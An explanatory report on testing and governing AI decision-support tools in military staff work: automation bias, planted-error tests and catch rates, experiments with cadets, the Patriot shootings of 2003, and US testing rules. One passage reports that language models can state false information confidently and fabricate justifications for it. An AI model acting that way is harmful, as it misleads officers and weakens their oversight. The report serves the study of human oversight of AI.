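# Testing and Governing AI Decision Support in Military Staff Work

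## Staff work, decision support and the human in the loop

A military commander with more than a few hundred soldiers works through a staff of officers who collect information, keep track of people and supplies, write plans and turn decisions into orders. All of this is staff work. Staff officers prepare and advise, but the heads of staff sections are not commanders, as the United States Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* explains, although a commander may authorise them to issue orders in his name. According to a 2018 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, the commander alone should be responsible for the decision and therefore has to be deeply involved in every step of the reasoning that leads to it.

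Software does a growing share of those steps, and armed forces say that a human remains in charge of the result. How much control that person has in practice depends on what information reaches them, in what form, and how much time they have to check it.

### The staff and its planning process

Armies that follow the American pattern number their staff branches. At every level, branch 1 handles personnel, 2 intelligence, 3 operations and 4 logistics. A letter in front gives the level: S for a battalion or brigade, G for a division or corps, J for a joint headquarters with several services, and C for a combined one with several nations. The G2 is therefore the intelligence section of a division or corps, or the officer who runs it. The chief of staff, called the executive officer in smaller units, directs and coordinates the branches. Boise State University's *Staff Positions* (2014) notes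 that the commander normally delegates all of this management.

The US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides the Army's planning method, the military decision-making process, into seven steps: receipt of mission; mission analysis; development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action; and production of orders. A course of action is one worked-out option for carrying out the mission.

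Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a river crossing in 24 hours. The executive officer alerts the staff, which gathers maps and the division's order. The guide tells commanders to leave at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so the brigade staff has eight hours to produce its own order. It sends the battalions a short warning order early so they can start preparing. Meanwhile, each branch updates its running estimate, a standing record of the facts and assumptions that matter in its field. In the guide's worked example, the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand. This figure becomes useful once somebody works out that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. That leads to two recommendations, to request 400,000 gallons more and, in case the fuel fails to arrive, to set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance. The S2 does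 the same with reports about the enemy, and the S1 with casualties and missing crews.

During mission analysis, the staff also writes down the criteria by which it will judge its options, before any options exist. The S3's planners might then develop three: cross upstream at night, attack the bridge directly, or wait for the fuel. The staff war-games each one, playing it through against the enemy's likely reactions, and compares the results in a matrix. The commander chooses one, changes it or rejects all three, and the staff writes the order. The page the commander chooses from already reflects dozens of smaller judgements, beginning with how the S4 interpreted a fuel report.

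### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that organises information or proposes options for a person who makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s and says the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no single clean definition of the newer, AI-enabled systems and describes them by six functions, all of which a full system performs.

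| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in reports, imagery, unit positions and supply data and keeps them in one current store | Links a new sensor feed to existing intelligence reports |
| Generate | Draws from the store what one user needs for one role | Lists for a logistics planner the units most likely to run short of ammunition, with ways to resupply them |
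| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer rearranges a screen around one assigned task |
| Automate | Performs steps that carry out a decision | Formats and sends target assignments, or drafts a change to an order |
| Share | Gives other authorised users parts of the store | Filters information by classification before release |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Passes a fire order to the Army's artillery control software without retyping |

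The fourth and sixth functions go beyond the usual meaning of "support". A system that has them helps with the choice and then transmits it, in some cases to the guns. Retyping an order by hand is slow and introduces errors, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are right to count its removal as a gain. But removing this step also means that a person sees the order one fewer time.

Wood and colleagues complain that debates about military "AI" group together systems with quite different faults, and the differences matter a good deal to anyone who has to check the output. A rule-based tool follows hand-written instructions, for instance to raise an alert when a unit has less than a day's fuel. The US Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s contained expert systems of this type. If such a tool errs, somebody can read the rule and find the gap. This isn't possible with a trained classifier, which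 learns from many labelled examples the pattern that separates, say, tanks from trucks. It tends to fail where conditions in the field differ from the examples. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the classic case of a tank finder trained on winter or European scenes and then used in a desert. They add that classifiers sometimes report wrong answers with high confidence, which makes the confidence score a poor guide to which answers need a second look.

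Large language models, trained on large amounts of text, produce text in reply to a request. A staff can use the same model to summarise reports and to draft an order. In a separate report for commanders, CSET treats this flexibility as a hazard because operators without a well-defined use case misuse the tool. It also warns that language models can state false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Gallitelli's main case in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) is COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a planning staff. An agent joins a language model to tools and memory so that it can pursue a goal over many steps, such as searching an intelligence store, measuring distances on a map and writing the plan. An error in an early step may affect every later one, and a reviewer who receives only the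 finished plan is unlikely to find it.

Products often combine these types. According to Palantir, its MetaConstellation product includes image recognition, text analysis, alerts based on user-defined rules, and a window for asking questions in plain English. An officer who asks whether "the AI" is reliable would need a separate answer for each of these four functions.

### In the loop and on the loop

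A human is in the loop if the system acts only after a person approves, and on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. *Beyond Targeting* proposes software that would keep a current draft of an ammunition order for the commander to review and send, which would put the commander in the loop. If the same order went out at six every morning unless the S4 cancelled it, the S4 would be on the loop. Maven Smart System, the best-known US decision-support system, sends fire orders to artillery units once a person approves them, so it has a human in the loop. Patriot and Aegis can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators have activated that mode, so an operator who watches and can stop them is on the loop.

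If an officer in the loop is too overloaded to respond, the action waits, whereas with the same officer on the loop it goes ahead. Being in the loop is often safer for that reason. But it means only that the officer must approve the action before it goes ahead, regardless of how much of the question has already been decided by then.

A logistics staff might have a thousand workable combinations of road, convoy and departure time. Software scores them all and displays the best ten in order. An officer must pick one before any truck moves, so there is a human in the loop. But narrowing a thousand options to one takes three tenfold cuts, and the software makes the first two. If the officer habitually picks the top option, the software makes all three. The scoring might also count travel time and fuel but not the refugees crowding one of the bridges. The best option overall could then rank 340th,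 and the officer could reject all ten without learning that it exists. She would have more control over the decision if she could change the weights and rerun the ranking, or look through a sample of the 990 discarded options.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same point about targeting in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. The software may give analysts a ranked target list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. They write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They support this with an invented scenario and no measurements, so the memo shows how the software could shape a decision but not how large the effect is.

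Human staffs also narrow the options. The brigade commander at the river saw three courses of action and none of the ones the planners had dropped, so it seems that narrowing cannot be the whole objection. But the commander can ask the S3, who was there during the planning, why nobody proposed crossing downstream. The staff had also written down the criteria before they developed the options. A ranked list is comparable only if the officer can find out what was considered in the ranking and what was discarded.

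### The case for the tools, and the main worry

The case for these tools begins with the fact that staffs often cope badly without them. Commanders frequently leave meetings without the knowledge they need because staffs present raw data without analysis, according to an article in Small Wars Journal. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) describes similar failures across several exercises. Modern sensors add more material than analysts can read. Planning is also slow. The American cycle for tasking aircraft takes 72 hours, and the target list locks 36 hours before the flights because a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. Matching aircraft and crews to targets takes 12 to 18 of those hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut that to a few, including review, with fewer people. They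 are encouraged by Maven, with which 20 people did targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003. However, their figures for air planning are forecasts for a system that does not exist, and they expect the hard part to be the data, much of which sits in the spreadsheets of individual squadrons and depots. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, points to a remedy other than software, reporting from the Army's training centres that staffs do better when they have practised the process beforehand.

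The main worry is that officers will approve the software's output without really checking it. In the air-planning proposal, software would generate the day's orders at the push of a button, and the only time needed would be for review and approval. Review would then be most of what humans contribute at that stage, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves list reasons to expect it to weaken. One is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Officers may also skip a check because they believe the software has already made it, and leaders impressed by the speed may cut the hours and people that judgement still needs. Gallitelli offers a precedent from Vietnam, where the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead and units inflated the count to please their superiors. By one later account, only 2 per cent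 of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure of success. It still guided how the war was fought, which is a reason to be less confident that a sceptical officer at the end of the chain is enough.

### Testing, evaluation and fielding

An armed force can find out whether its officers check an AI system's output or merely approve it, but only if it distinguishes between testing, evaluation and fielding, which people conflate in ordinary speech. Testing means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. In fielding, someone with the authority to do so decides to put the system into use and accepts the remaining risk.

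Suppose testers give a fuel-planning tool 200 past problems and it solves 184, a test result of 92 per cent. Whether that is good enough depends on a threshold that somebody should have written down beforehand. If the threshold was 95 per cent, the tool fails its evaluation. A general could still reasonably field it for routine resupply, where a depot officer recalculates each request anyway. The same general could reasonably refuse a tool that passed, because the coming campaign is in mountains and all 200 problems came from flat country. Neither decision changes the outcome of the evaluation, and fielding a tool is not evidence that it works.

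Those 200 problems also tested the software alone. CSET advises commanders to consider the human-machine team "as a single system", and only a test of that team can support a claim about human control. The test has to be operational, with typical officers doing realistic tasks under realistic time pressure. The testers have to know which of the tool's recommendations are wrong so that they can see how many the officers catch. CSET also recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a tool, and that units using one be certified regularly.

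Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want the tools in command centres during real operations, partly so that engineers get feedback from users. This has some merit, because no exercise can fully reproduce those conditions, but it means fielding the tools before much of the testing is done. Unless somebody records the wrong recommendations and what the officers did with them, the feedback will mostly consist of how often the staff used the tool and whether they liked it.

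## Measuring whether people catch a machine's errors

The approval rate, meaning the share of all recommendations that reviewers accept, does not measure whether they catch errors. Suppose officers at a headquarters approve 980 of a planning tool's 1,000 recommendations in one month. If 20 of the recommendations were wrong and the officers rejected those 20, no error got through. If 50 were wrong and the officers rejected 20 of them, 30 wrong recommendations became orders. The officers could also have approved 20 wrong recommendations and rejected 20 good ones. The approval rate is 98 per cent in all three cases.

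| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Errors that pass | Catch rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| Second case | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 40% | 98% |
| Third case | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 98% |

Unlike the approval rate, the catch rate can show whether oversight works. It is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. Calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and an ordinary log doesn't record that.

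### What an evaluator can measure

An officer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100 per cent. An evaluator therefore also needs the wrongful rejection rate, the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. In the third case this rate is 20 out of 980, or about 2 per cent. Often such a mistake only wastes the hour it takes to redo a fuel calculation, but it can also be disastrous. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the cruiser's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

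Review time is the easiest thing to record. If checking a fuel figure means opening three unit reports, and the typical approval takes 15 seconds, the officers are not opening the reports. But a ten-minute review doesn't show that an officer checked the figure, since the officer may have spent most of that time on the telephone.

Evaluators usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave it to four Brazilian Air Force image analysts who had just written a target report by hand. The analysts rated mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 and effort at 5.0. A later trial with software could compare its scores with these. Lower scores could mean that the software had taken over the tedious part of the job, or that the analysts had stopped checking its output.

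Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A common way to measure it is to freeze an exercise, blank the screens and ask the officer questions such as where the second battalion is and how long its fuel will last. An officer who can't answer is poorly placed to notice a bad recommendation, even if all the recommendations they have approved so far were good. Asking after the exercise is less reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of modern "glass cockpit" aircraft in simulated flights with automation failures, and found they were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there.

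Finally, an evaluator can compare the team with the human alone and with the machine alone. In a pilot study, Dantas and colleagues tested analysts and an offline language model separately, but not together. On a ten-question test of target-identification doctrine, both the analysts and the model, which had access to the manual, scored 8. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average and the model 7.1. Suppose an analyst and the model each miss two questions, with no overlap. Working with the model, an analyst who always knows when to overrule it would score 10, one who always defers to it would score 8, and one who picks the wrong side of every disagreement would score 6. A score below 8 is plausible, since *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the more capable of the two would have done alone.

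### Planting the errors

A catch rate based on errors from real operations is unreliable because it leaves out the errors nobody noticed. Testers avoid this problem by planting errors themselves.

Testers first run the tool without a human on cases to which they know the right answer, which gives the tool's own error rate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that operators can calibrate their reliance only against a defined performance baseline. If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, an officer who accepts 95 per cent of its output is relying on it too much.

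The testers then make some of the outputs wrong. They might route a convoy over a bridge that can't carry the trucks, or leave one battalion out of a fuel total. They should also delete some correct alerts, since a missing warning is an error too. Officers work through the mixed set with their usual screens and deadlines. They know, as they would in service, that the tool can be wrong, but not where or how often. If they reject or correct 16 out of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 80 per cent.

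Twenty errors are too few to measure a catch rate precisely. If officers catch 16 of 20, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 74 to 85 per cent. But if the tool errs in 2 per cent of cases, a realistic test needs 10,000 recommendations to contain 200 errors. Packing the errors in more densely would shorten the test but change how people behave. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A test in which half the recommendations are wrong will therefore probably overstate how well officers catch errors. It would be better to divide the recommendations among many officers, for example 100 officers who each see 100 recommendations, two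 of them wrong.

The planted errors also need to be realistic. According to Kahn and colleagues, current AI errors are often plausible but false. A tester in a hurry will plant something absurd, so errors the tool made on its own in the first run are better material. Airports already run a similar test during live work by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage to see whether the screener reacts. A headquarters could do the same with false recommendations, provided someone reliably removes each one before it becomes an order.

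### Missed alarms and false ones

In the 1990s, psychologists began planting machine errors to study automation bias, with cockpits in mind. This bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission) or to follow a wrong prompt (an error of commission).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared lay people's error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with the aid and half with only their instruments. Aviation Today reports that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the students without it did better, with far higher response rates.

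*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on the same events with and without an aid, and found a modest improvement on the events where the aid worked. People made the omission errors only because they had an aid, so general carelessness doesn't explain them. Whether the aid helps on average depends on how often it fails. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people handle 90 per cent of events correctly without the aid, 93 per cent when they have it and it works, and 60 per cent when they have it and it fails. The aid then improves the average if it fails on fewer than about one event in eleven. An average also counts all mistakes equally, and the few events that a good aid misses may well be the strange and dangerous ones.

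Students in a simulator are quite different from a division staff. The result for the glass-cockpit pilots suggests that professional experience doesn't fully protect people from missing a machine's errors. That result may not apply to staff officers, though, because they mostly read text and maps, while pilots watch instruments.

### The public and the cadets

Horowitz and Kahn studied the question in a national security context in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults, again lay people, in nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only urban adults.

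Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep their answer or switch. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. People were more likely to switch when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Over-reliance also varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate it.

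In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier sample. The main comparison covered only cases where the AI's advice was wrong, in the easier rounds where participants could check the answer against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, they estimated that a cadet had an 8.3 per cent chance of following the wrong advice, against 18.2 per cent for someone in the comparison group. The catch rates were therefore about 92 and 82 per cent.

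The difference between the cadets and the public is real and probably good news, but it is hard to interpret. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance when there are two possible answers, and taking advice isn't obviously a bias in someone who is guessing. The gap remains after Kahn and colleagues adjust for the practice score, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Half of the advice was also wrong, far more than any army would tolerate in a fielded tool. The experiment tested only errors of commission, since participants never had to notice that an alert was missing.

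Their finding of "algorithm aversion" also looks doubtful. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. For the cadets this is 229 trials out of 516. That total seems to include every easier round with AI advice, since 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which comes to about 519. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, most of them had already identified the aircraft correctly and were counted as rejecting the advice because they didn't change their answer. A wrongful rejection rate would have to be calculated from the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the first answer. The same coding would count a cadet who made the AI's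 mistake before seeing its advice as having resisted it, which makes the 92 per cent a little too high as well.

### Soldiers and serving officers

Two larger claims about soldiers rest on weaker measures. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real AI targeting tool. Its abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if they expected many civilian casualties. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias,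 and he complains, fairly, that legal scholars often assert such bias without data.

Shereshevsky describes a difference in approval rates, which shows that these soldiers trusted the software less than they trusted an intelligence officer. The comparison would look the same if they approved too many bad strikes from both sources. To rule out automation bias in the sense that matters for oversight, experimenters would need to include strikes they knew to be wrong and count how many the soldiers refused. He calls it a single study with clear limitations.

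Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed serving officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses, with more than 800 observations because each officer judged nine scenarios. The scenarios described a new AI system in a large war and varied nine features, such as its precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human, 0.59 for fully autonomous ones, and 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths.

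Lushenko thinks these sensible preferences contradict the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. That seems to go too far, because nobody in the survey had an error to catch. The scenario told the officers how precise the system was, which they would have to find out for themselves in a headquarters. The cadet experiment also gives a reason to doubt that stated trust predicts behaviour. Kahn and colleagues measured both, and participants' trust in AI was not significantly related to whether they followed the wrong advice.

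The West Point cadets were good at resisting bad advice about aircraft, but young officers in general may not be. In Lushenko's follow-up survey, nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission.

People may also barely use the advice. The Australian Army Research Centre reports an experiment that put participants in realistic simulations and recorded their decisions about lethal force. It concludes that researchers shouldn't assume people give a tool's data any weight. An officer who ignores the tool can have a high catch rate and still gain nothing from it, which is another reason to test the same officers without it.

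### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the system's criteria, which were very broad because they had to cover many types of missile, and the battery received no valid reply from its identification equipment. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq,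 and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. Their battery was also short of communications equipment, so they had a limited view of what else was in the air. The board thought that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This makes sense against a heavy missile attack, which Patriot was designed for. But in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force also criticised the identification equipment and the poor links between units. It wanted operators to have more control, with changes to the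 software, displays and training.

With those numbers, even rare classification errors are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that every sortie passed a Patriot radar and that the system mistook one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It would report 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so about four in five "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. Crews who had learned to trust the display were poorly prepared for that airspace.

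The shootings seem to be only partly a case of automation bias, though many people treat them as the standard one. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, but they had a minute, a partial view of the airspace and had been trained to believe the machine. Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the organisation, not the individual operator, when soldiers follow procedures that require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. Two shootings also can't establish a catch rate, which would require knowing how many false missiles other crews looked at and let pass.

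### Whether the remedies work

Training is the usual remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In a separate experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. People learned to question a prompt but still didn't look for problems when no prompt appeared. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error, which should concern any headquarters that relies on a second signature. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education explains why the cadets did better, but they say they can't prove it. After they adjusted for other differences between participants, a background in AI did not predict resistance to wrong advice, so any benefit of education may not come from general courses on AI. Practice at finding planted errors, including missing alerts, seems more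 promising.

Commanders may prefer to tell officers that they will answer for the result, but this had no significant effect on performance when Mosier and colleagues tried it with their pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but telling people they are accountable apparently doesn't make them feel it.

Explanations have the most uneven record. Among the Israeli soldiers, more detailed information closed the gap in approval between the software's recommendations and the human officers'. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation, and it may be, but without known errors the rise in approval could equally mean that the soldiers found bad recommendations more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested lay people who had AI help with judging reviews and answering law-school admission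 questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the team's results over AI help without explanations. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, likewise warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, most of all among people who know little about AI. The review found more promise in designs that make people verify the output independently. For a fuel estimate, such a design would link to the unit reports behind the figure instead of giving a fluent explanation of why the figure is right.

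A confidence display can help only if the confidence is accurate. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. A truthful label would be informative in real life, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets who gave it weight gained nothing from it. An exaggerated label from a supplier would presumably have influenced them just as much.

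*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several ways of forcing people to slow down when using AI advice, with 199 lay people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to wait before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Everyone in the aircraft experiments also had to answer before seeing any advice. If answering first helps people resist bad advice, those experiments will overestimate how often a staff catches errors when its software shows the recommendation first.

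Some decisions leave no time for a delay, as with the Patriot crew, who had one minute. A pause also does little for an officer who has nothing to check the recommendation against. Most staff work allows more time than air defence, so users' dislike of the delay is a likelier obstacle. Buçinca's participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A headquarters that chooses its software by asking users which version they prefer may well pick the one with the lowest catch rate.

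## Rules for testing military decision support in the United States, Britain and NATO

A binding rule at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, requires testers to evaluate AI systems together with the people who use them. But the rule excludes generative AI, including language models. The department relies mostly on guidance and general principles for language models, and since January 2026 it has aimed to field new models within a month of their release.

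The binding rule is DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024 by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent test office. The guidance comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI adoption across the department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, dates the principles to 2020 and 2021 in its review of 14 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*.

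| Document | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Testing the operator with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Yes, as an internal order | Every part of the department that acquires an AI system, except for generative AI and reinforcement learning | Testers must evaluate the human-machine team |
| CDAO's test frameworks and generative-AI toolkit | No | Any programme office that chooses to use them | One framework deals with operators and software together |
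| Six responsible-AI tenets (May 2021) | Weakly, as a memo | The whole department | Training, monitoring and user feedback |

### What the manual requires

The manual separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. They never see the fourth, the independent test set. It must share no examples with the other three, represent real operations and include conditions missing from the training data. For example, a model trained to find tanks in European scenes would be tested on desert scenes before it was used in a desert war.

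Precision and recall are among the measures for the model itself. If a set of images contains 100 tanks and the software marks 90 objects, 80 of them tanks, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision about 89 per cent. These figures show which kind of mistake an officer has to guard against. The 20 missed tanks could lead to errors of omission, and the ten false marks to errors of commission.

The manual makes testing the model alone optional, listing what such testing "may include". It requires testing the model as part of the whole system, including the human-machine team and the consequences of possible errors. Testers also look at the tasks the person and the software share, how easy the software is to use, how often the system performs its tasks correctly and how quickly it responds. The manual recommends cognitive and physiological measurements of operators to inform the system's development.

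These requirements are sensible, but a tester could meet several of them without learning whether officers catch errors. The manual defines workload as how much work the system can handle, whereas the NASA questionnaire measures the strain on a person. Accuracy is also ambiguous when the "system" includes the human. A team is 97 per cent accurate if its tool is right 97 per cent of the time and its officer approves everything. A team is also 97 per cent accurate if its tool is right 90 per cent of the time and its officer catches 70 per cent of the errors and rejects nothing that is correct. Only the second officer prevents any mistakes, seven in every 100 recommendations, and testers would have to report the catch rate separately to show this.

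The manual also requires operational testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue while the system is in service. An update can change the errors a tool makes. Officers who have learned that their fuel planner confuses gallons with litres will look for that error, and they may overlook a battalion that the new version leaves out.

In May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The services' own test agencies run most of the tests, so the cut doesn't end operational testing, but it leaves fewer people outside the services to check whether a test was any good.

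### The gap for generative AI

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train classifiers, because the test office considers it the most mature area for operational testing. The office plans to extend the manual to generative AI when suitable procedures exist. Leaving generative AI out of a detailed manual until then is defensible, because testers have an agreed way to score the detection of tanks in a photograph but not a summary or a plan.

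The most detailed test rules therefore cover the tools whose errors are easiest to count. The manual covers a classifier that labels vehicles but not a language model that drafts a course of action. If a product combines image recognition with a language model that answers questions, the manual on a plain reading covers only the image recognition.

Language models may still be subject to some test requirements. DoD Instruction 5000.98 (2024) sets the department's general policy on operational testing, and DoD Manual 5000.96 (2024) deals with software, which includes language-model products. Both took effect on the same day as the AI manual. But a general software test can show that a tool runs, loads quickly and suits its users without measuring how often it invents facts or whether anyone notices.

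CDAO's guidance partly fills the gap. Under the DoD manual, the office issues methods and best practices for testing AI, and its frameworks include one on human systems integration, the study of how people and equipment work together. It has also worked on a toolkit for generative AI. This guidance can help a programme manager who wants to test officers and a language model together, but no rule requires that test. Managers who are behind schedule can skip it, so the guidance will probably have the least effect on the programmes that most need it.

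### The tenets of 2021

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which say that its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense added six tenets for putting them into practice. These cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, the responsible AI "ecosystem", and the workforce.

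The tenet on warfighter trust comes closest to testing the operator. It calls for training and for a test framework with real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. GAO explains that the department's 2022 implementation plan treats responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption. That makes sense where officers ignore a good tool, as some of the Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiments may have done, but the emphasis on building trust is a weakness where officers already trust a tool too much. In the West Point experiment, stated trust also didn't predict who would follow bad advice.

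The tenets are binding only to a degree. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, calls the document a memo and "not a department instruction", but adds that the department has signalled that its staff should implement it. The 2020 principles have more force for systems under the AI test manual, because testers must consider them when judging whether a system is effective and suitable. That requirement is also missing for generative AI.

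GAO still treated the principles, the tenets and the 2022 plan as the department's approach in October 2026, but their future is less certain. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), Hegseth's January strategy directed CDAO to align existing AI policy guidance with the strategy.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* calls for an "AI-first" force. It sets a goal of deploying new frontier models, the most capable that developers offer, within 30 days of release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

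The department's main reason is competition. In a January speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". He said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The argument has some merit, because if approval takes a year, staffs will always work with old models, and an old model may well make more mistakes than its replacement. Delay can also leave a headquarters doing by hand what a rival does with software.

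But the department can't know that one risk outweighs the other unless it measures both, and critics reply that a month is too little time for evaluation. Whether a month is enough depends on the scope of the test. In a planted-error test, an officer who reviewed 100 recommendations at five minutes each would need a little over eight hours. The testers could prepare cases with known answers before the model came out. They would then have to run the new model, pick out realistic errors, test the officers and analyse the results. A well-staffed team could probably finish these steps in 30 days for one task, such as fuel planning.

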